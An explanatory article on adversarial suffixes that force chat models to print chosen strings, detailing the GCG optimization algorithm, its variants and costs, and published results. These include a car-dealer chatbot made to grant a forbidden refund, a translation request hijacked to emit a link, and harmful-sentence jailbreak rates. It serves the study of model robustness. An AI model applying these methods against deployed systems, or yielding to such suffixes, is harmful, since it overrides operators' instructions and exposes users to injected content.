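# Adversarial suffixes that force a language model to output a chosen string

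## What it means to force a model to say a given string

In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) asked Meta's chat model LLaMA-2-7b-chat to repeat a string of nineteen digits. The model refused, saying the digits might promote illegal activity. When they instead sent it a long message of computer-generated gibberish, it printed exactly those digits.

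The gibberish is an adversarial suffix, a run of input that an optimization program picks to make a language model output a text chosen in advance. That text, the target string, can be a number, a web address or a paragraph of prose. Researchers have studied similar misleading inputs for more than a decade, at first mostly in image recognition. Methods that work reliably on chat models date from 2023, when Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) appeared. Most of the experiments on forced strings use this search method.

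Forcing a model's output can do harm because other software often acts on what a model writes, though a chatbot that only prints strange digits harms nobody. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that a program may build a command from a model's output and run it without human oversight. An attacker who controls the output can then control which command runs.

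### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. LLaMA-2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries. Common words usually have their own token, while rare words are split into several pieces, or even into single characters or bytes, according to the course notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*. Practically any text can therefore be written as tokens, including a row of random digits or a web address that appeared nowhere in the training data. But some token sequences change when they are converted to text and split into tokens again, so a prompt that works as a list of token numbers may fail when somebody pastes it into a chat window.

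At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token has some probability, however small, at every step.

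The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole string is therefore a product. Write x for everything the model reads before its answer and t₁, t₂, …, tₙ for the tokens of the target t:

p(t | x) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Long targets are harder to force because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a target has nineteen tokens and each has probability 0.99, the whole string has probability 0.83. If each has probability 0.5, the string has a probability of about one in 520,000. A single token with probability 0.001 limits the whole string to at most 0.001. Search programs use the negative logarithm of this product, called the loss, which is a sum over tokens and is lower when the target is more probable.

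### How probabilities become an output

The simplest rule for picking a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. It is deterministic, so the same model and prompt give the same answer every time. Most chat services use some form of sampling instead, since greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so it occasionally picks an unlikely one.

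What it takes to force a string depends on whether the model uses greedy decoding or sampling. Under greedy decoding, each target token only has to be more probable than any other token, and in the toy case a probability of 0.44 is enough. If every token in a nineteen-token target is the most probable at its step, with probability 0.44, greedy decoding prints the target every time, while plain sampling prints it about once in six million tries. A success under greedy decoding can therefore be much weaker than it looks. The digits example did not depend on the decoding method, because the gibberish raised the probability of the whole row from roughly 0 to roughly 100 per cent.

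A setting called temperature allows for behavior between the two rules. The software divides the logits by a number τ before the softmax, and a small τ sharpens the distribution. In the four-word example, the leading word's probability rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1. Other common settings discard the least probable tokens before the draw, so some strings have probability zero for a given prompt.

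So the word "reachable" needs a threshold. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) distinguishes a weak sense, in which the model produces a sentence with nonzero probability, from a strong sense, in which some starting text makes the model produce it almost surely. A well-trained model already reaches every meaningful sentence in the weak sense, which nearly restates the fact about softmax above. An attacker has control only when the sentence is reachable in the strong sense. Under greedy decoding, an output counts as reachable if at least one allowed prompt produces it.

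### What surrounds the suffix

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Control tokens show where each message begins and ends and whether it belongs to the system, the user or the assistant. The pattern of these tokens is called the chat template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation of a widely used software library, stresses that a chat-trained model still continues a sequence, as every language model does. Templates differ between models, even those fine-tuned from the same base, and the wrong control tokens make a model perform far worse.

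The user normally fills in only one part of the sequence. Ahead of it stands the system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that users usually do not see. After it come the markers that open the assistant's turn. Everything the model reads apart from the suffix is the context, and with s for the suffix the full input is

x = (c₁, s, c₂)

where c₁ is the context before the suffix and c₂ the context after it. In another experiment by Geiping and colleagues, with a web address as the target, c₁ held the system prompt, the opening markers and a polite request to translate a Chinese sentence. Then came 256 tokens of meaningless Chinese characters, which the search was free to choose, and c₂ was only the formatting for the reply. The search changes s and leaves the rest alone.

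GCG needs white-box access to identify which changes help, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute how the loss responds to the input. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. A customer of a closed service usually sees only the model's output text, which NIST's scheme classifies as black-box access or close to it.

### What alignment training changes

Safety training changes the probabilities of a model's outputs, but it doesn't make any string impossible for the model to write. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. Instruction tuning continues this training on examples of requests and good responses. Preference alignment makes answers that people preferred more probable than answers they rejected. All three stages adjust the same weights, and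 so the same probabilities.

For one common recipe, reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the ideal end point has a formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give it as

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the probability of the text y under the original model, r(y) is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. As long as the reward is finite, the exponential is positive, so a text that was possible before training stays possible after it, though it may become very rare. If its reward is 10β lower than another text's, its probability relative to that text falls by a factor of about 22,000. Korbak and colleagues also describe a yes-or-no rule, for example for a system that must never curse, which multiplies the probability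 of forbidden texts by exactly zero. The simplest way to get that behaviour is to discard offending answers after the model has written them, which amounts to a filter outside the model.

Real training only approximates the formula, and the formula also omits the prompt. In a chat, the model has a separate distribution over answers for each prompt. Training can make a string less likely after the prompts used in training but leave it likely after some strange prompt. The suffix search looks for such prompts.

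Measurements of trained models show that alignment greatly lowers the probability of unsafe answers but does not reduce it to zero. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) took 200 unsafe answers and compared the log-probability of each token before and after alignment. Between positions 20 and 100 of the answer, the average drop across three models was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with the paper's own. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual unit, a typical token became about 27 times less likely with the standard method and about 8,100 times less likely with the paper's. The paper's method makes unsafe text much harder to produce by chance, deep into the answer as well as in its opening words. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds evidence in selected models compatible with a broader hypothesis, that this kind of training alters refusals more readily than it alters what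 a model knows, but warns against treating it as a general law.

### A forced string is a narrower goal than a jailbreak

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user that aims to get around restrictions on the output, for instance to obtain help the model would otherwise refuse. Any answer that complies will do, so if A is the set of all such answers, the attacker wants the sum of p(t | x) over every t in A to be high. A may contain an enormous number of wordings. Someone forcing a string needs p(t | x) to be high for one particular t, and an output with even one wrong character is a failure.

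The string also need not be forbidden content; it could be nineteen random digits. In NIST's classification, forcing a string fits best under integrity violations, where the attacker makes a system work against its intended purpose, while jailbreaks belong under misuse. A program can check for a forced string by comparing it with the output, but a person or an automated judge has to decide whether an answer to a forbidden request really complies.

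Jailbreaking and forcing a string use some of the same methods. Many automated jailbreaks search for a prompt that forces the model to begin with an affirmative opening such as "Sure", then rely on the model to continue complying. These jailbreaks force only the first few tokens, whereas forcing a full string means getting the model to output every token in it.

A prompt can also succeed trivially by including the target string and asking the model to copy it. Most models will repeat some digits when politely asked, although LLaMA-2 failed to do so, and nobody would call that request an attack. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023), which searched for prompts that make two older models produce a specified output, prevented copying by requiring that the prompt and output share no tokens. Some later experiments don't have such a rule, and a success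 rate means less when copying is allowed.

### Three things called "universal"

The term "universal" came into this field from computer vision. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) computed a single pattern of small pixel changes that fooled an image classifier on pictures not used in the search. Patterns made for one network, VGG-19, also fooled every other network tested more than 53 per cent of the time. The paper called its patterns "doubly-universal" because they worked across both images and networks. NIST calls an attack universal if it works across separate queries and transferable if it works on models other than the one it came from. For suffixes, the corresponding terms are "context-universal", for a suffix that works in many different contexts, and "transfer", for success on another model.

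The claim that every target is reachable is a different kind of claim. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) study it in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*. A function is surjective if every possible output has some input that produces it, and they prove that several standard building blocks of modern networks are surjective for almost every setting of the weights. However, their inputs are freely chosen vectors, while real prompts consist of tokens.

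A context-universal suffix is a single suffix that forces the model to output a chosen string in every context. Surjectivity means that every string is the output for some input, possibly a different input for each string. Neither property implies the other. Every string might be reachable, but only through prompts that fail when one word of the system prompt changes. Or a single suffix might force one sentence in every context, while no input produces many other sentences.

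Mathematicians use "universal" in yet another sense, to describe the range of functions that can be approximated. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that a small network with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class, given a suitable soft prompt (input vectors that need not match any real token). Each function needs its own prompt.

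The loss used to find a suffix depends on the target string, so a new target means a new loss and normally a new search. The suffix that produced the nineteen digits is not a general way to produce other numbers. An attack can avoid a new search for each target only if it takes the target from the context. For example, Geiping and colleagues optimized a suffix over many different system prompts and got the model to repeat system prompts that the search had not seen. Such a suffix makes the model copy text, so an attacker cannot use it to force a string that is not in the context.

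### Existence, search and length

It is possible to prove that a prompt producing the target exists without finding that prompt. Jiang and Haghtalab say explicitly that their result does not guarantee that anyone can find the input with feasible computation.

Finding a suffix that forces a given string by trying every possibility is infeasible, because the number of 256-token suffixes over LLaMA-2's vocabulary has more than 1,150 digits. A successful search proves that a suffix exists for that target, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists, since the method may have been too weak to find it.

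*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) examines how long a prompt must be to force a given output by fixing a number k and considering which outputs the model can reach with a prompt of at most k tokens.

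## How the search finds the tokens

Searching for an adversarial suffix is an optimization problem. The attacker fixes the target tokens t₁, …, tₙ and the context (c₁, c₂), then looks for the m tokens of the suffix s that make the loss as small as possible:

L(s) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | c₁, s, c₂, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Measuring the loss of one suffix takes one run of the model, called a forward pass. The program places the target after the prompt, as if the model had already written it. The model predicts the next token at every position at once, so the pass gives the probability of each target token given the tokens before it.

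LLaMA-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of just 20 tokens, far too many to try. A search could instead start from one suffix and repeatedly make the best single-token change, but testing every such change to a 20-token suffix would take about 640,000 forward passes at each step.

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, avoids trial and error by computing the slope of the loss with respect to every adjustable number and changing each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A suffix can't be adjusted this way because its tokens are discrete. Tokens 4,211 and 4,212 may be unrelated words, with nothing between them. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which uses slopes to guess which token changes are worth testing and then tests them by running the model.

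### A slope for every possible swap

A model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding, which it looks up as a row in a large table. This lookup has no slope for the search to follow. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding prompts that activate a chosen feature inside a model, explains that GCG avoids this problem by representing each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the table gives the same row as the lookup, but it also works for values between 0 and 1. A vector with 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog" doesn't correspond to any token, but the model can still compute a loss from it, so the loss has a slope in the direction of "dog".

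Write gᵢ(b) for the slope of the loss with respect to token b's entry at position i. Replacing token a with token b at that position takes a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's entry from 0 to 1. If the slopes stayed the same all the way, the loss would change by

ΔL ≈ gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a)

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to attack text classifiers. One forward pass and one backward pass to compute the slopes are enough to give an estimate for every swap at every position, all 640,000 in the 20-token case. To rank the candidates for one position, the program needs only gᵢ(b), because gᵢ(a) is the same for all of them.

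However, the estimate can be badly wrong. Slopes describe very small changes, but a swap replaces one token entirely with another. The loss can curve between the two tokens, so a swap estimated to lower the loss may raise it.

### One step of GCG

The search starts from arbitrary tokens, often a row of exclamation marks, and repeats the same step hundreds or thousands of times:

1. Compute the slopes for the current suffix.
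2. For each position, make a shortlist of the k tokens with the most negative slopes.
3. Build a batch of B new suffixes. Each is a copy of the current one with a single change: at a random position, a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every suffix in the batch and keep the one with the lowest measured loss.

"Greedy" in the method's name means that the search keeps the best option at each step, and is unrelated to greedy decoding. "Coordinate" means that the search changes one position at a time.

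The program measures the loss instead of relying on the slopes because the slopes can rank tokens in the wrong order. Suppose the current suffix has a loss of 6.0, which gives the target a probability of e⁻⁶, or about 0.25 per cent. According to the slopes, putting token C at a certain position should lower the loss by 2.0, and putting token D there should lower it by 1.5. But forward passes give a loss of 6.3 with C and 4.9 with D, so the program keeps D, and the target's probability rises to about 0.74 per cent. The wrong ranking does no harm here because the shortlist only has to contain some good tokens.

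Versions of GCG differ in what they do when no suffix in the batch has a lower loss than the current one. The algorithm that Zou and colleagues published still switches to the best suffix in the batch, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. *The Safety Operator* (2026), which uses GCG to find tokens that go after a safety instruction, accepts a new suffix only if it lowers the loss. Under this rule the loss never rises, but the search can get stuck at a suffix that no single swap improves.

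The search usually ends in gibberish because the loss doesn't reward readable suffixes. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) found that for LLaMA-2 chat models, gibberish prompts often gave the target text a lower loss than natural prompts did.

The same procedure works with other losses. In his thesis *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) replaced the loss on a target string with the distance between the model's internal activations and a chosen pattern that makes a model answer in German. The search found suffixes that had almost exactly this effect, although the loss did not specify any words of the answer.

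### When the search can stop

The loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, so a loss below ln 2, about 0.69, means that the whole target has a probability above one half. That probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so each target token must also have a probability above one half at its step. The probabilities at each step add up to 1, so no other token can be as likely, and greedy decoding reproduces the whole string.

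The test is stricter than necessary. The nineteen-token target with a probability of 0.44 per token fails it with a loss of about 15.6, although greedy decoding prints that target every time. The program can instead check whether each target token is the most probable at its step. This takes almost no extra computation, because the forward pass that measures the loss also gives the probabilities of all the other tokens.

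The summed loss matters more for sampling. With plain sampling, the model prints the target in about half of all tries at a loss of 0.69 and in 95 per cent at a loss of 0.05.

Some papers report the total loss over the target tokens and others the average per token. Cherepanova and Zou give the average, so readers have to multiply it by the number of target tokens before applying the ln 2 test. An average of 0.1 over ten tokens adds up to 1.0, which means a probability of about 37 per cent for the whole target.

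The loss covers only the target, so the model may keep writing after it. In one of Cherepanova and Zou's examples, LLaMA-2 output the target sentence, "Thanks for letting me know about the change in this deal", followed by a promise to update its records. To make the output stop at the target, an attacker can add the end-of-message token to the end of the target.

### What a search costs

Geiping and colleagues tested 512 candidates per step for 500 to 3,000 steps, depending on how hard the problem was, so finding one suffix took between 256,000 and about 1.5 million evaluations of the loss. Even so, each step tested only a small fraction of the possible swaps. With 256 suffix positions and a shortlist of 256 tokens for each, there are 65,536 shortlisted swaps, and the full vocabulary allows about 8.2 million. A suffix that has to work in many contexts takes more computation, because the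 program averages each candidate's loss over several of them.

Testing the candidates takes more than 99 per cent of the computation. It requires 512 forward passes, while computing the slopes requires only one forward pass and one backward pass. A backward pass is usually estimated to take twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the slopes take the equivalent of three forward passes.

A finished suffix can stop working when it is pasted into a chat window, because the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may not reproduce the tokens the search chose. For example, if the search placed the token "th" directly before the token "e", the pasted text contains "the", which the tokenizer will probably turn into a single token. The model then receives a sequence whose loss the search never measured, with the later tokens one position earlier.

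Geiping and colleagues, like Zou and colleagues, often limit the search to tokens made of ASCII characters (the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation marks), which makes suffixes less likely to change when they are converted to text and back to tokens. A program can also test every candidate this way and discard the ones that change. Both methods leave fewer suffixes to choose from. An attacker who can send token numbers directly to the model doesn't need either method.

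### From HotFlip to GCG

None of GCG's parts was new in 2023. HotFlip, a method by Ebrahimi and colleagues, changed single characters to mislead a program that sorted news articles by topic. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about Soweto switched the program's label from "World", with 57 per cent confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95 per cent. HotFlip used the gradient of the loss to find swaps that would raise the loss, because its aim was a wrong answer. A search for a forced string uses the same gradient to find swaps that lower the loss.

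In 2019 Eric Wallace and colleagues used gradients to find universal triggers, short token sequences that cause errors on many different inputs. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) reports that these triggers caused targeted errors in sentiment analysis and could make a reading-comprehension system give an arbitrary answer. Wallace's group also tried moving through the embedding space in small steps and taking the nearest real token, but HotFlip's estimate found triggers faster, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (Chacko, Biswas and colleagues, 2024).

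AutoPrompt, from 2020, already used slopes to shortlist candidate tokens, then tested each candidate exactly. At each step it chose one position in advance and tested replacements only there. ARCA, from the 2023 paper *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, also worked on one position at a time. GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. In a test by Zou and colleagues on one chat model, GCG produced 88 of 100 target strings exactly, while AutoPrompt produced 25. A plausible reason is that AutoPrompt wasted a whole batch of tests whenever the chosen position already held a good token.

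### Searching between the tokens

GCG changes one token per step, which is slow for a long suffix. Relaxed methods change all positions at once by allowing mixtures of tokens during the search and turning the mixtures into real tokens later.

*Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) describes one search method. Each position in the suffix has a weight for every token in the vocabulary, and the weights at a position add up to 1. At each step the program multiplies every weight by exp(−η·g), where g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and η is the step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. For example, if two tokens have weights of 0.5 each and slopes of +1 and −1, a step of size 0.1 changes their weights to 0.45 and 0.55. After many steps one token usually has most of the weight,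 partly because an extra term in the loss favours concentrated weights.

After every step, the program picks the token with the largest weight at each position, measures the loss of the resulting real suffix and keeps the best suffix so far. Each step computes one set of slopes and tests one suffix, whereas a GCG step tests 512. Biswas and colleagues report a median loss close to zero within about 200 steps on five models from 2023 and 2024, when the targets were affirmative openings. They also prove that the basic method converges to a point where the slope is zero, though that point may not be the best one. The proof does not cover the version used in their experiments, which adds an optimizer.

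Every relaxed method is weakest at the step where it converts its result back to real tokens. A mixture of 60 per cent "cat" and 40 per cent "dog" may give the target a very low loss even though neither word does alone. PEZ, a method from 2023, is meant to reduce this problem by computing the slopes at the nearest real tokens and applying them to the continuous vectors. In the comparison by Zou and colleagues, neither PEZ nor GBDA, a relaxed method from 2021, produced any exact matches. Chacko and colleagues instead pull the vectors towards the average embedding, near which most real tokens lie, and take the nearest token for each at the end. They report that their method is a hundred times as fast as GCG and produces more successful jailbreaks.

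Akar also ran his search with soft suffixes, which he never converted back to real tokens, to see how well any input could meet the objective. Every real suffix is also a possible soft suffix, so no real suffix of that length can beat the best soft one. The gap between the two measures how much the restriction to real tokens worsens the result, provided that the optimizer has found the best soft suffix.

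### How much the slopes contribute

In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 optimizers on four open models, giving each run about as much computation as one original GCG search. They used affirmative openings as targets, ranked the optimizers by the lowest loss each reached, and averaged the ranks. HotFlip came last, and the relaxed methods PEZ and GBDA also did poorly. Two variants of GCG did best. PAL, which changes how the program samples candidates, had an average rank of about 3, and MAC, which carries over slopes from earlier steps, had about 3.5. GCG itself averaged about 4.5. PAL's lead over GCG was barely significant, since the paper's statistical test required a difference of 1.48 between average ranks.

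A version of PAL that replaces the slopes with random numbers reached an average rank of about 5, roughly level with GCG, so much of the method's power must come from measuring many candidates and keeping the best. But PAL itself, with the same sampling, ranks about two places higher, so the slopes do help. A search without slopes can run without the model's weights, but it still needs the target's probability after every change, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

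If rough slopes are good enough, it may be possible to compute them faster. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) trained a linear formula to predict the slopes from the model's internal state, which makes the backward pass unnecessary. The search still uses the exact loss to choose which swap to keep. Their version of GCG processed about 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second as GCG with exact slopes. It jailbroke Qwen2.5-3B, a 2024 model, on 50.9 per cent of one set of requests, compared with 49.4 per cent with exact slopes and 5.9 per cent with random suffixes and no search.

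The speedup probably depends on the settings. In a search with 512 tests per step, the slopes account for so little of the arithmetic that removing them would save almost nothing, so the measured speedup must come from much smaller batches or from delays that a count of arithmetic leaves out. The formula also needs retraining for each model and type of target.

In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG with the free tokens before the user's request instead of after it. This raised the share of successful jailbreaks from 45 to 60 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it from 94 to 71 per cent on Mistral-7B. Moving the tokens to the other end of the request after the search had finished sometimes made a failed attack succeed, though some of that gain comes from having a second try. The search itself is unchanged, since placing the tokens first only moves text from c₁ to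 c₂. These are all jailbreak rates, and placement could matter less, or more, when the output has to match a string exactly.

### Random strings with equal computation

Affirmative openings are easy targets in one respect, because chat models often start their answers that way. *Claudini* (2026) used harder targets, each made of ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The suffix had 15 tokens, and the prompt contained no other request. Each search was limited to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which allows at most about 300,000 forward passes of a 7-billion-parameter model at this length. That is close to the lower end of what Geiping and colleagues used.

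The table gives the average final loss for some of the methods. Judging by their size, these losses are averages per token. If LLaMA-2 gave all 32,000 tokens the same probability, its loss would be 10.4 per token.

| Method | Year | Five models | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal triggers | 2019 | 8.23 | 8.12 |
| AutoPrompt | 2020 | 9.24 | 7.55 |
| GBDA (relaxed) | 2021 | 11.01 | 12.15 |
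| ARCA | 2023 | 7.11 | 9.51 |
| PEZ (relaxed) | 2023 | 11.21 | 10.86 |
| GCG | 2023 | 4.43 | 4.15 |
| Regularized relaxation | 2024 | 16.48 | 13.53 |
| Projected gradient descent (relaxed) | 2024 | 4.44 | 3.54 |
| ADC (relaxed) | 2024 | 4.47 | 6.63 |
| GCG with tuned settings | 2026 | 3.26 | 3.05 |
| Best method designed by an AI agent | 2026 | 1.85 | 4.49 |

GCG clearly beats its forerunners on average, although ARCA did better on both Gemma models tested. Relaxed methods vary enormously in performance. Projected gradient descent, which adjusts token weights much as the method of Biswas and colleagues does, matches GCG, while the method of Chacko and colleagues does worse on LLaMA-2 than a uniform guess. A fast jailbreak method may therefore be useless for forcing an arbitrary string. This does not refute the jailbreak results of Chacko and colleagues, because any complying answer counts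 as a successful jailbreak and *Claudini* removed the parts of each method that serve only jailbreaks.

The last row comes from an automated research loop in which AI agents read the code and results of 33 published methods, wrote new optimizers, tested them and tried again about a hundred times. The best optimizer, written by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, extends ADC, which starts from mixtures of many tokens and gradually narrows each mixture down. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm. The agents mostly combined existing ideas and tuned them, and tuning alone took GCG from 4.43 to 3.26.

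The improvement is large on some models and absent on others. On Llama-3-8B, which the agents had not used during development, the loss fell from 3.55 with GCG to 0.77. On LLaMA-2, the new method did slightly worse than plain GCG. A loss of 4.15 per token there means a typical target token had a probability of about 1.6 per cent, so the search was far from forcing the string.

Suffixes with almost no loss existed for these random strings, but GCG did not find them in hundreds of thousands of evaluations. A 15-token prompt can contain the 10-token target and ask the model to repeat it. An agent running GPT-5.5 noticed this within eight attempts and started the search from the target itself. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the loss to 0.04 per token, while GCG from an ordinary start ended at 7.62. *Claudini* excluded the trick from its main comparison because it does not improve the optimizer.

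## What has been forced, and how often

Papers on forced strings use "success rate" for two different quantities. Some give the share of answers in which one finished prompt produces its target, while others give the share of targets for which the search finds a working prompt. Geiping and colleagues mostly measured how reliably single prompts work, on a handful of targets. Zou and colleagues and Cherepanova and Zou counted targets by the hundred. (Andy Zou co-wrote the GCG paper, James Zou the study of gibberish prompts.)

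### Digits, a web address and a refund

The suffix that produced the nineteen digits has 256 tokens. Geiping and colleagues sampled 50 answers to it from LLaMA-2-7b-chat, and all 50 contained the whole row, so the true rate is very likely above 94 per cent. They call it a 15-digit number in their text, but the printed example has 19 digits. LLaMA-2-70b-chat, which has ten times as many parameters, output a row of digits just as reliably.

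They also restricted which tokens the search could use, for both the digits and a second target, a promise of a refund. The percentages below are averages over 50 sampled answers from the 7B model. A dash means they reported no result.

| Tokens allowed in the suffix | Size of the set | Row of digits | Refund promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | 25,420 | 100% | 91–100% |
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | 100% | – |
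| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | 100% | 10% |
| Single characters | 94 | 31% | – |

The poor result for single characters probably comes from the search, not from a shortage of prompts, because 94 characters can fill 256 positions in about 10⁵⁰⁵ ways and there are only 10¹⁹ strings of nineteen digits. GCG had similar trouble with emoji and with sets of fewer than 94 characters, such as invisible characters.

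In the refund example, the model plays a car dealer's chatbot. Its system prompt says that all sales are final and that it must never give a refund, whatever the complaint. The user asks for a refund on a $100,000 Honda Civic and adds 64 tokens of gibberish. The chatbot agrees and asks for the customer's bank details. The attack worked in every sampled answer from the 7B model but scored about 43 per cent on the 70B model, so size may have helped the model resist here, although it made no difference with the digits.

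Non-alphabetic tokens were enough for the digits but almost useless for the refund, probably because the successful refund suffixes contain many fragments of the promised sentence, such as "glad" and "bank", which can't be written without letters. The non-alphabetic set seems to include digits, since one printed suffix contains a 1. The experiments allowed suffixes to contain parts of their targets.

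The web address forced by Chinese characters is harder to explain by copying, because the search could choose from only 700 tokens, all of them Chinese. The address leads to a YouTube video and was probably in the model's training data, so Geiping and colleagues repeated the experiment with an address that was new to the model. This also worked in every sample. Across the models they tried, the familiar address was generally easier to force, but results varied a lot between runs, and one search on Vicuna-7B found no working prompt. They suggest that an attacker could persuade somebody who doesn't read Chinese to paste such a text into a chatbot for translation, and the answer would then contain the attacker's link.

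Forcing a string can also affect what the model writes after it. One suffix made the model state that Dwight Schrute, a character in the sitcom *The Office*, is president of the United States, and the model then added details it invented. Another suffix, meant to waste the operator's computing power, had the target "Hello There" repeated 24 times. After some repetitions the model began producing gibberish and didn't stop, so its average answer grew from 128 tokens to 6,019.

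The longest target was the paper's own abstract, a paragraph of more than 120 words. The first page shows a long gibberish message, followed by the abstract as LLaMA-2-7b-chat's answer. The success rate was 62 per cent.

That figure is an average of relative substring overlap, which is how Geiping and colleagues define success. For each answer they measure how much of the target it contains in one piece, then average over the 50 samples. An average of 62 per cent could mean that 31 answers contained the whole abstract and 19 contained none of it, or that every answer contained about 62 per cent of it and the model never printed the full abstract. The same doubt applies to the 70B refund and to the Schrute example, which scored 83 per cent. It doesn't apply to the digits, which scored 100 per cent, because the average can be that high only if every answer contains the entire target.

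### One hundred harmful sentences

These examples show that the search can force particular strings, but not how many it could have forced. Measuring that requires fixing a list of targets in advance and counting the failures as well. Zou and colleagues did this in 2023 with their benchmark AdvBench, which includes 500 sentences that a chat model shouldn't write, including threats, insults and misinformation. The sentences are 3 to 44 tokens long, with an average of 16.

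Each of the first 100 sentences had its own GCG search, which ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step. The user's message contained no request, only 20 adversarial tokens. A search succeeded only if the model output the exact sentence. GCG succeeded on 88 sentences with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model derived from Meta's original LLaMA, and on 57 with LLaMA-2-7b-chat. (One passage of the paper gives 55 for LLaMA-2, but the results table and the overview give 57.) With only 100 targets, the 57 per cent success rate has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

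On LLaMA-2, AutoPrompt forced 3 of the 100 sentences. Its average loss was 0.9, compared with 0.3 for GCG. If these are averages per token, as seems likely from their size, a typical target token had a probability of 41 per cent with AutoPrompt and 74 per cent with GCG. The gap in exact matches is much wider because a single wrong token means the whole sentence doesn't match.

On Vicuna, suffixes forced 88 per cent of exact strings and jailbroke the model on 99 per cent of harmful requests. On LLaMA-2 the two rates were almost equal, at 57 and 56 per cent, although forcing an exact string is a narrower goal than a jailbreak and so ought to be harder. This may be because the prompt in the jailbreak test contained the harmful request in plain words, which could trigger a refusal that the suffix had to overcome, whereas nothing in the prompt for the exact-string test indicated the target.

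Better searches would probably have forced more of these sentences. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) repeated the task of forcing harmful strings from Vicuna-7B and matched GCG's success rate with about half as many loss evaluations. A version that chose replacement tokens at random, without using gradients, still beat the original GCG by about 30 per cent.

### Eight hundred sentences from four sources

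AdvBench contains only harmful text, so it is a poor guide to how often arbitrary strings can be forced. Cherepanova and Zou used it as one of four sources in 2024 and took 200 targets from each. The other three sources were the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, the titles of news articles, and the first sentences of corporate emails. One target was "Pet of the Day: September 27, 2017".

The prompts again had 20 tokens. Each search ran for 1,000 steps with 256 candidates per step, a total of 256,000 evaluations, the same as in the searches by Zou and colleagues. One search took about half an hour on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip. The model then answered at temperature 0, which is effectively greedy decoding, and an answer counted as an exact match if it included the target, whatever followed.

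| Model | Wikipedia | News titles | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |

The last column nearly repeats the earlier experiment, with 55 per cent for LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 57 before, and 81 per cent for Vicuna-7B, compared with 88. Samples of this size could differ this much by chance. The rates in the other columns are lower. Averaged over all four sources, the search forced 36 per cent of the targets from LLaMA-2-7B and 56 per cent from Vicuna-7B. These rates are for one prompt length and search budget. Increasing the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised the Wikipedia figure for LLaMA-2-7B from 40 to 67 per cent.

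Copying the target into the prompt explains few of these successes. On average, a prompt shared only about two tokens with its target, and prompts that shared more were not significantly more successful.

Cherepanova and Zou compared the meaning of each answer with that of its target and found that most answers were either identical to the target or far from it. In a typical failure, the model replied that the message was cryptic. Some answers were near misses. For example, when the target described an album by the pop group Glukoza, Vicuna-7B attributed it to a different Russian band. If answers with nearly the same meaning as the target are counted as successes, the Wikipedia figure for LLaMA-2-7B rises from 40 to 51 per cent.

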